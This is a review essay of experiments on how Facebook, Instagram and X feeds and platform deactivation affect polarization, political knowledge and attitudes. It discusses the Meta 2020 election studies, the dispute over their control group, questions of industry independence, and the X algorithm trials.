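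Even if the effect is real, it may reflect changed beliefs rather than changed preferences. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on news knowledge, but they were also less likely to believe three false stories, two of which accused Biden of serious crimes.

The clearest effect was on political participation, which fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout didn't change noticeably, and the trials ruled out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. People who leave Facebook can't post there, so the fall in participation is only weak evidence of how much they wanted to take part.

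The trials did seem to change how much people wanted the platforms themselves. After the 2018 trial, people who had left Facebook valued it less than before and used it less. In 2020, people paid to leave for six weeks still spent 23% less time on Facebook, and 15% less on Instagram, than the control groups in the weeks after the payments ended. Of all the results in these trials, this looks the most like preference change, but it could also be learning if people had expected to miss Facebook and found that they didn't.

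### When leaving made people less tolerant

A trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina shows how much the setting can affect the results. For *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues recruited Facebook users who followed at least one local news or political page and rarely used Twitter or Reddit. They asked a random half of 556 people to leave Facebook for one week in July 2019, around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when discussion of the war intensifies. The researchers predicted that the leavers would feel more warmly towards other ethnic groups, but the leavers reported lower regard for those groups than the people who stayed.

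The effect came mostly from people living in ethnically uniform areas, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Facebook may be one of the few places where people in these areas hear from other ethnic groups. Arceneaux and colleagues relay the Bosnian team's conjecture that people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other groups express contrition, while those who left talked about the war mainly with their own group.

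A trial this small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 SD or more, unless adjusting for participants' earlier answers makes the estimate more precise. It was therefore important to repeat the trial. *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) reports a replication in Cyprus. It found no overall effect, but the effect of leaving Facebook again depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline networks were.

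Arceneaux and colleagues combined the deactivation studies and found an average effect on polarization centred on zero. That average covers feelings between parties in some countries and between ethnic groups in others, so it could be near zero even if Facebook raised hostility in one setting and reduced it in another.

### Six weeks away and a world without Facebook

The 2020 trials measured only the effect of using social media in the weeks before an election. In Dolan (2024), *Did Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election?*, Gentzkow distinguishes this from how the world would have looked if Facebook and Instagram had never existed. He does not rule out that the platforms add to polarization over longer periods. They may also have done so before 2020, in which case people who left that autumn would have left with opinions the platforms had already influenced.

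Felton (2026) points out that published trials usually have one person quit while many of her immediate peers keep using the platform, whereas critics of social media mostly worry about what happened when nearly everyone joined. A participant who leaves Facebook still hears at dinner about arguments that took place there, and newspapers still report on them.

*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (2025), the newest large project, covers more countries than earlier trials but does not test longer absences. It plans for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their social media use for two weeks. With two equal groups, the trial could detect an average effect of about 0.06 SD. A single country would contribute about 350 people, enough to detect only about 0.3 SD, so the trial is better suited to comparing groups of countries, such as richer and poorer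 ones, than to studying any one of them. Its main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups, and well-being. None of these measures preferences directly, and neither do most outcomes in the earlier trials, except votes and the value people put on Facebook.

### Taking chatbots away

Researchers could pay a random half of a group of daily chatbot users to stop for a month. This would test whether daily use keeps renewing the temporary shift in priorities that *Deflecting the Value Compass* found after a single session. Researchers would ask both halves to make trade-offs, such as a promotion against more time with their families, before, during and after the month. If daily use does renew the shift, only the users who stop should return towards their earlier priorities.

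Chatbots are harder to remove from people's lives than Facebook. Someone who gives up ChatGPT can open Gemini instead, and she may still read AI-written summaries above her search results. A trial would have to cover all chatbots and use tracking software on phones and computers to check compliance, since no one company can close all the accounts. People who depend on chatbots at work would also demand more money or refuse to take part, which would leave mostly lighter users, whose preferences have probably shifted least.

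Participants who did stop using the chatbot would lose its practical help as well as its conversations. Someone who suddenly has five more hours of paperwork a week may come to value free time more, regardless of what the chatbot used to tell them. To separate these effects, researchers could give another group a chatbot that helps with paperwork and code but declines to discuss personal or political questions. If that group's priorities changed as much as those of the people who stopped altogether, losing the conversations would be the more likely cause.

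## The 2020 election studies run with Meta

To isolate the effect of a feed, researchers have to change what it shows while people keep their accounts, which deactivation trials don't do. In autumn 2020 Meta let outside academics run such experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in the same project as that year's deactivation trials. Some participants saw the newest posts first, some saw no reshared posts, some saw less from people who shared their politics, and some saw no political adverts.

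### Who controlled what

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the project in August 2020 as a partnership between its own researchers and independent academics (Facebook, 2020). Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. According to Stars and Stripes, Meta approached them early that year, and they chose 15 colleagues from nearly 100 scholars affiliated with Social Science One, an earlier initiative that used Facebook's data to study social media and elections.

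The academics proposed the research questions and designs. Meta could refuse a design only if it was illegal, threatened users' privacy or wasn't feasible (Center for Social Media and Politics, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, 2023). Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, said in an interview that some academics had wanted to invent new kinds of feed and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta didn't allow it (Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, 2023).

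Meta also kept the raw data on individual users. Its researchers wrote the code that turned this data into usable variables, the academics reviewed the code, and both sides analysed the results. The academics could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, but preferred to have no financial tie to the company. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys with Meta.

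Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection, according to the working-paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The academics took no pay from Meta for the project and used other funding for research assistants, but several, including Stroud and Tucker, declared that they had received research funding from Meta.

The researchers preregistered their analysis by filing a public plan of their outcomes and tests before they had the data. This makes it hard to hide an unwelcome result or to search through hundreds of outcomes for a striking one. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

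### Newest posts first

The first trial replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds for three months around the election. The researchers had predicted that this would reduce polarization. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes.

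The change to people's feeds was large. On Facebook, the share of political content rose by 15.2%, from 13.5% of the feed. Content from sources that Facebook classed as untrustworthy rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. Uncivil posts fell by 43%. Instagram's feed changed less. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 22.1%, and uncivil posts did not fall.

People also used the platforms less. Participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut daily time by about a fifth. Some of that time went to other recommender feeds. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that participants spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok and 5.63 more hours on YouTube over the whole study.

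This trial comes closest to isolating a recommender's effect, because participants in both groups kept their friends and accounts. But most friends of the people with a chronological feed still had ranked feeds, which could have influenced what those friends posted and shared. So people with a chronological feed could still see posts that the algorithm had helped make popular.

### No reshared posts

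Another trial removed reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds for three months. Critics of social media often blame resharing for the spread of inflammatory posts. The researchers expected that removing reshared posts might reduce polarization but would also leave people knowing less about the campaign.

Political news in the feed fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, and posts from groups and pages replaced them. Participants clicked and reacted less, but they spent only about 5% less time on Facebook.

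Polarization did not change significantly. News knowledge fell among the participants, although it's less certain that it would fall among all Facebook users. The surveys could therefore detect a change in what participants knew, but they detected no change in political attitudes over the same three months. Removing reshares had deprived participants of reliable news as well as rumours.

The people in the trial were also unusual. Iyer reports that only 1.3% of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw the invitation agreed to take part. Researchers can weight the answers to make the sample resemble Facebook's users in age or politics, but they can't correct for every difference between people who volunteer and people who don't.

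### Less from like-minded sources

If feeds polarize people by showing them mostly content from their own political side, showing them less of that content should reduce polarization. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested this with 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

A Facebook classifier scored each user's likely politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers scored pages and groups by their audiences. For participants classified as conservative, Facebook moved posts down the feed if they came from friends, pages or groups with scores of 0.6 or more. For participants classified as liberal, it did the same for sources with scores of 0.4 or less. The demotion covered all posts from these sources, because even holiday photos can signal which side someone is on. The researchers used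 the strongest demotion that didn't leave some people with a nearly empty feed.

Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. On a typical day, someone in the control group saw 143 of these posts and someone in the treated group saw 92. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, a smaller increase than for posts from sources that leaned neither way. Uncivil content and content from repeat spreaders of misinformation both fell a little. Treated participants were more likely to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly compensated for seeing fewer of them.

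Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight attitude measures they had named in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in partisan claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The minimum detectable effect for affective polarization was 0.019 SD, about half what it would have been without adjusting for earlier answers.

The eighth estimate was for the effect on how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology. It was less precise, at 0.056 SD with a range from almost zero to 0.11. If the effect is real, people who saw less content from their own side became slightly *more* consistent partisans, but it wasn't significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

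The effect also did not vary detectably with age, political extremity or years on Facebook. If the null result arose because Facebook had already influenced long-standing users as much as it could, newer users should have responded more. But this comparison is a limited test of that explanation, because few people join Facebook in the middle of an election campaign, and even recent members have grown up among people who use it.

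For ethical reasons, the researchers also only reduced like-minded content and did not increase it. Nyhan and colleagues point out that increasing it may not have the opposite effect of reducing it. A person's views may harden when her feed fills with content from her own side, then stay that way when the feed becomes more mixed.

### Six weeks without political adverts

The advertising trial covered the six weeks before the election and was larger, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta replaced every political advert in some participants' feeds with a non-political one. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. About a fifth of the political adverts on Facebook used "lookalike audiences", in which Facebook's algorithm finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's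 list.

In the published version of *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found that removing political adverts had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, participation, turnout or support for Trump. They ruled out effects larger than 0.043 SD on either kind of polarization they measured and 0.024 SD on opinions of Trump. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political adverts a week, but the median was 9.1 because a minority saw far more. On Instagram the average was 6.2.

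In one apparent exception, removing only the targeted adverts raised the vote score for Trump by 0.027, on the same −1 to 1 scale as in the deactivation trial. The unadjusted p-value was 0.0069, but the result wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. It is also hard to explain as a real effect, because removing all political adverts had no such effect, opinions of Trump didn't change along with the vote score, and the result came mainly from people who would have seen few adverts anyway.

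The campaigns' choices help explain why the trial found so little effect. Campaigns mostly showed adverts to people who already supported them. Of the presidential adverts the control group saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. The trial is therefore only weak evidence about what adverts could do if campaigns aimed them at undecided voters.

An average can also hide an effect on a small targeted group, a criticism that *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes of research focused on average effects. Allcott and colleagues tested for differences by party, by race and ethnicity, and between undecided and decided voters, and found no significant ones. They could not test every group a campaign might have targeted.

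Despite its large sample, the trial could not rule out that political advertising on Facebook was worth the money. Its results are consistent with as many as 30 extra net votes per $1,000 spent, while an earlier study of television adverts estimated about six. An effect too small for a large trial to detect could therefore still be worth paying for.

### Large changes in feeds, no detected change in polarization

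| Trial | Main change on Facebook | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, three months | Untrustworthy content up 69%, uncivil content down 43% | None detected |
| No reshared posts, three months | Political news down by more than half | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded sources, three months | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected; smallest detectable effect on affective polarization 0.019 SD |
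| No political adverts, six weeks | 23 political adverts a week down to none | None detected; effects above 0.043 SD ruled out |

These percentages make the change in political exposure look larger than it was. The like-minded trial removed about 51 like-minded posts a day. If 13.5% of them were political, as in participants' normal feeds, the trial removed about seven political posts a day from people who might also encounter politics on television and in conversation. The chronological feed increased untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds, but that content still made up less than 5% of what people saw.

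The trials are good evidence against the claim that adjusting the feed in any of these ways during a presidential campaign would quickly make Americans less polarized. Like the deactivation trials, they offer much weaker evidence about gradual change.

The studies also measured mostly political outcomes. Questions about parties, candidates and elections would not show whether ranked feeds make people care more about status or less about privacy.

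### Who saw which news, and how falsehoods spread

Other papers from the project are observational and describe what circulated on Facebook. One, led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, covers 208 million American adults and about 640,000 links to political news between September 2020 and February 2021. For each link, the researchers counted how many users could have seen it, how many did, and how many clicked or reacted.

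The researchers measured segregation by comparing the audiences of the news that conservatives and liberals saw. For example, if the average conservative saw news from sites with a 70% conservative audience, and the average liberal from sites with a 35% conservative audience, the gap would be 35 percentage points, which was roughly the gap on Facebook. Segregation was higher among people who saw a link than among those who could have seen it, and highest among those who engaged with it.

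Far more links had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. Of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, though these links were a very small share of the total. Audiences were more politically segregated for content from pages and groups than for posts from friends.

It is hard to tell from these records how much of the growing segregation came from the algorithm and how much from users' own choices, because a ranked feed learns from what people click. Wagner told Stars and Stripes that a Meta researcher threatened to take their name off the paper because they thought its language overstated the platform's effect. The two sides eventually settled the dispute, and the researcher stayed on as an author.

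*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election* (2024) traced the spread of about a billion reshared posts. Ordinary content mostly reached large audiences through pages, which broadcast to many followers. Misinformation relied more on long chains of individual users, and a small number of very active people did much of the spreading. The reach of misinformation dropped sharply during periods of aggressive moderation around the election.

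A later paper from the project, which the Center for Social Media and Politics lists in *US 2020 Election Study*, covers networks of accounts that hid who ran them. These networks reached at least 37 million American Facebook users, or 15% of the platform's active US adults. Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, with help from users who had no connection to them but reshared their posts.

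### The dispute over the control group

In the chronological-feed trial, untrustworthy content rose when the researchers switched off Facebook's algorithm, so the algorithm seemed to protect people from misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, which appeared in *Science*, as the trial had. They argued that the control group did not have Facebook's usual algorithm, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to the news feed around the election, some of them meant to slow the spread of voter-fraud claims. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

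Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of how often people viewed links to news sites. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the share was lower for a little over half of the trial.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About 4.4% of the content in the chronological feed was untrustworthy, compared with 2.6% in the control feed, so the chronological feed had 69% more. Suppose the emergency changes cut the control feed's share by 24% throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed. Facebook's usual ranking would then have shown 2.6 / 0.76, or about 3.4%, and the chronological feed would have had only 28% more. If the cut applied only after election day, the chronological feed would have had about 46% more. To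 reverse the result, the changes would have had to remove about 41% of the control feed's untrustworthy content throughout the trial.

Both figures are only illustrations, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that false claims about the election may have surged at the same time, in which case the 24% figure could understate how much the emergency changes removed.

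The timing of individual changes is also uncertain. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One change demoted posts that matched keywords about voter fraud until Meta withdrew it on 30 November. Another demoted probable hate speech and incitement until early December. Meta brought both back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The public still doesn't know when most of the others started or stopped.

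Some of Meta's election protections may have begun before the trial did. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, told Stars and Stripes in 2023 that Meta already had some of its most aggressive protections in place in the months before the election. A comparison of the weeks before and after election day would miss the effect of those earlier measures.

According to Jackson, the researchers who ran the trial stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caution is reasonable, but readers could not learn from it that the ranking system changed during the trial.

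The trial's attitude results are still valid as a comparison between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but they are less informative about its ordinary feed. If the usual ranking makes people more hostile by promoting inflammatory posts, and the emergency changes demoted those posts, the control group received a milder version of the ranking being tested. The claim that Facebook's algorithm reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources still holds for that autumn, but the size of the effect in normal times is unknown.

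The other trials are less exposed to this problem. In the like-minded trial, the control group's share of like-minded posts stayed close to 53.7% throughout, so the intended contrast did exist. The advertising trial ended on election day. But none of them describes today's Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that later changes made news less visible.

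### Independence by permission

Wagner spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and interviewed 41 people. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission". They could work freely within limits that Meta set.

Wagner told Hendrix that the academics on one paper had asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After the journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team on the project was working with a different kind of it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders who don't know what data a company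 records may not know which questions to ask.

Meta also influenced the order in which results appeared. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Wagner noted that there could be an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. Most of the first headlines were about Facebook not changing people's minds.

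Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, encouraged that reading in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023). He wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone. *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Stroud and Tucker had stopped Meta from releasing his statement before the papers came out.

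Tucker responded to the wider criticism by telling Times Higher Education that the project shows how valuable access to platform data is. Without Meta, the academics could not have altered so many people's feeds and linked the results to surveys. They had expected suspicion, so they refused payment, preregistered their plans and insisted on control over the text. Wagner accepts most of this but objects to who gets to decide whether such research happens.

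Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that companies' control of information and funding can distort what scientists learn about their products. The 2020 project's safeguards were strongest against altered or suppressed results and weaker against a narrow choice of experiments. The feed trials removed or demoted parts of the existing feed, or replaced its ranking with chronological order. None tested a ranking designed to reduce hostility, so the trials can't show how much a better algorithm might achieve. The safeguards also did not require Meta to publish a log of changes to its feed. Such a log would have made the dispute over the control group much easier to settle.

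### What researchers can get access to

The project deposited de-identified data with ICPSR, a social science archive at the University of Michigan, so other researchers can check and extend its analyses. Repeating the trials is harder, and Jackson reported that Meta had no comparable partnership for the 2024 election.

Researchers have lost some of their earlier access to Meta's data. Bagchi and colleagues noted that Meta had not updated the dataset behind their analysis since 2022. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to track how public posts spread. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, lets approved researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Applicants must work for an academic or non-profit institution, which excludes most newsrooms. The library shows how many views a post received but not which users saw it, so researchers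 can't link what a person saw to their later survey answers.

European law gives researchers more access to platform data. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, eligible researchers can ask a very large platform directly for data that is already public. For non-public data, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security before it orders the platform to provide access. For Meta, that regulator is in Ireland. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025 and list individual users' exposure histories and the results of companies' own feature tests among the data researchers may request.

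In principle, this could remove the need for a company's permission. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public debate, and a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. Access also depends on enforcement. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made even public data too difficult for researchers to obtain.

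Article 40 also gives researchers a right only to data. With exposure histories and repeated surveys, they could track how Europeans' preferences change alongside what platforms show them. They would still need Meta's agreement to randomly assign people to different rankings in its apps, as the 2020 project did.

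## Feed experiments run without the platform's help

Researchers can change people's feeds without the platform's consent by paying users to change a setting it already offers, or by asking them to install software that rearranges posts in the browser. Experiments on X using each method have detected political effects, while the Meta trials detected almost none on Facebook and Instagram.

### A seven-week trial on X

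In 2023, X users could choose between two tabs. "Following" listed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. "For you" was an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from strangers. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this choice to run a trial independently of X. The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States and randomly assigned each of them to one tab. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on their assigned tab and returning for a final survey about seven weeks later. Of those recruited, 4,965 returned.

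Before the trial, 76% of these people used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological feed. The trial therefore contained two experiments, one with the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed and one with the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed. In each, the researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who didn't.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of attitudes to policy and current news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had a much smaller estimated effect, 0.017 SD in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. Averages for some individual outcomes show the same pattern.

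| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with Republican policy priorities (0–100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

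Partisanship and affective polarization did not change in either experiment. The estimated effect of switching on was −0.004 SD, precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 0.04 SD.

Policy priorities come closest to preferences, because participants had to rank policy areas against each other. Their rankings shifted by 0.11 SD towards issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Even this shift could partly reflect changed beliefs, since someone may rank crime higher because she has come to believe from her feed that it is rising. Answers to the questions about Trump and Ukraine depend even more on what people think has happened.

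The shift came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Across a population, this pattern would move the average to the right and widen the policy gap between the parties, even if their supporters' feelings about each other stayed the same.

### Why switching the algorithm off can change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose the algorithm shows a woman posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If researchers later move her to the chronological feed, she still sees his posts because she follows him. Her opinions may stay the same, and so may those of similar people who keep the algorithm.

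A switch-off trial measures only the part of an earlier effect that fades during the trial:

effect of switching off = −(earlier effect × share that fades).

If the algorithm moved long-time users 0.12 SD to the right and a quarter of that shift fades, the trial will show a shift of 0.03 SD to the left. If none of it fades, the trial will show no shift, just as it would if the algorithm had never influenced anyone. The X data rule out a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 SD, so if long-time users had already moved by 0.12 SD, no more than about a quarter of that faded in seven weeks. The same reasoning could explain why Meta's chronological-feed trial detected no change in attitudes.

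The researchers offered participants extra money to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, algorithmic and chronological. A language model then labelled the posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts made up 33.0% of the algorithmic feed, only one point more than in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one.

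The researchers also checked whom 2,387 participants followed after the trial. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, and no more likely to follow liberal ones. People who had switched it off followed similar kinds of accounts to people who had kept it on.

The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from the chronological tab at the end of the trial. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that tab was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had stayed on the chronological feed. No such difference existed before the trial. If the switchers had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have been more conservative than before. The estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 people ran the extension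 at the end, and probably only about 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

New follows probably can't explain all of the asymmetry. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, or about ten people among those whose accounts the researchers could check. Anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by 7.4 points, twice as much. New follows could have sustained the whole shift only if people who already followed conservative accounts added more of them. Otherwise, some opinions must have lasted without further posts to reinforce them.

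If this explanation is right, leaving a platform should have effects that switching off the algorithm does not, because people who leave also lose the posts of everyone they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite the fall in issue polarization in the 2018 Facebook trial and the possible loss of votes for Trump in the 2020 trial as evidence. This support is weak, given how little the 2020 trial detected.

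### How strong the evidence for the asymmetry is

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the two effects differ. To check for a difference, Gauthier and colleagues tested whether switching the algorithm off had an equal and opposite effect to switching it on. They report the results only in the supplementary information, but the published estimates allow a rough version of the test. Equal and opposite effects would add up to zero. For the attitude index, the effects add up to 0.14 SD, with a standard error of about 0.05. Chance would produce a sum that far from zero less than 1% of the time, so the asymmetry in attitudes is unlikely to be a fluke. Engagement rose by 0.14 SD with the algorithm on and fell by 0.055 SD with it off, but the same calculation does not show a clear asymmetry.

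The size of the switch-on effect is less certain. The comparison of 1,206 people found an effect of about 0.12 SD, which, judging by its margin of error, was about the smallest effect it could reliably detect. With so little statistical power, the estimate may well be too high, as in the 2018 Facebook trial. The researchers also asked the policy and news questions only in the final survey, so they could not check whether the groups started out alike in their views on Ukraine or their policy priorities, as they could for party, age and education.

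The finding also depends on analysing the two starting groups separately. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered the trial as a comparison between an algorithmic group and a chronological group. The public part of the entry doesn't mention splitting people by the feed they started on, but some of the entry is hidden. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, a member of the team, said they had not expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional. If we ignore the starting feed, the published estimates imply a difference of about 0.02 SD between everyone assigned to the algorithmic feed and everyone assigned to the chronological one, which is indistinguishable from zero. The split makes sense because switching the algorithm on and switching it off are different treatments. But the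 researchers hadn't predicted the asymmetry, which makes replication more important.

People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, because the algorithmic feed was the default. They were slightly older than the others and more likely to be white, have a college degree and use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. Reweighting can't correct for differences they did not measure. For example, people who dislike having an algorithm choose for them might also react more strongly when they have to use one.

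Many of these people had probably used the default feed before opting out of it. This is a problem for the claim that the algorithm's effects persist, because if earlier exposure had already shifted their opinions permanently, switching the algorithm back on should have added little. The claim can still be true if they opted out early, or if the algorithm changed after Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022. But the trial did not compare people who had never used the algorithm with people who had just started.

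No one in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect persists by combining results from two different groups of people. A direct test would move users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, move them back, and survey them again some months later.

Dropout and noncompliance are smaller problems. Of the people who had to change feeds, 22.7% dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which involves removing the surplus people from the group with less dropout and repeating the comparison. They do this once without the highest scorers and once without the lowest. They concluded that dropout did not meaningfully affect the findings. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension confirmed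 the setting for 89% of those who ran it. Estimates for people who complied were similar to the intention-to-treat effects.

The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which on X happened to be more conservative. By his reasoning, the same kind of ranking could push opinion left on a platform where left-wing political posts were the most engaging.

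### Re-ranking posts through a browser extension

The X trial tested the whole algorithm, so it cannot show which posts changed people's opinions. A browser extension can vary a single kind of post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024 preprint; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports a ten-day trial with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign.

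Each time a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to a server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. The server then returned the feed in a new order, with a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened.

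For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In a parallel trial, it inserted hostile posts at random positions, about one for every 30 posts. The inserted posts came from other participants' feeds because the researchers couldn't access all of X's posts. Each trial had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

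Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Neither result is strong by itself, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.036. But the two trials had separate participants, and warmth changed in opposite directions, as predicted. Combining them gives a p-value of about 0.003.

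The two effects are similar in size even though the treatments differed greatly. One group saw 91% fewer hostile political posts than its control group, and the other saw 23% more. If each post had the same influence, cutting exposure should have had a much larger effect than raising it, but the estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain the similarity. *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, a press release by Beckwith from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes the changes in exposure as small, which fits the 23% increase but hardly the 91% reduction.

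Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects with about three years of change in affective polarization in the United States. But they measured warmth the day after the trial ended, so they cannot say how long the change lasted. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. The final survey showed no significant difference in emotions. The change in warmth towards the other party may have faded more slowly than the change in anger, or it may have disappeared soon after it was measured.

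Demoting hostile posts affected people who already used the algorithmic feed, whereas switching the algorithm off did not change such users' attitudes in the earlier trial. The follow mechanism may explain the difference, because the chronological tab keeps showing posts from followed accounts, while the extension demoted hostile posts from any account, including followed ones. The trials also measured different outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

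Their results on affective polarization are harder to reconcile. An audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, relative to a chronological feed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. If such posts make people colder toward the other side, switching the algorithm on should have raised affective polarization, but Gauthier and colleagues detected no such effect. The algorithm may have added too few hostile posts to matter. Timing may also explain the difference, since the re-ranking trial took place during an election campaign and its participants were surveyed immediately afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues also combined affective polarization with partisanship,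 which rarely changes in a few weeks.

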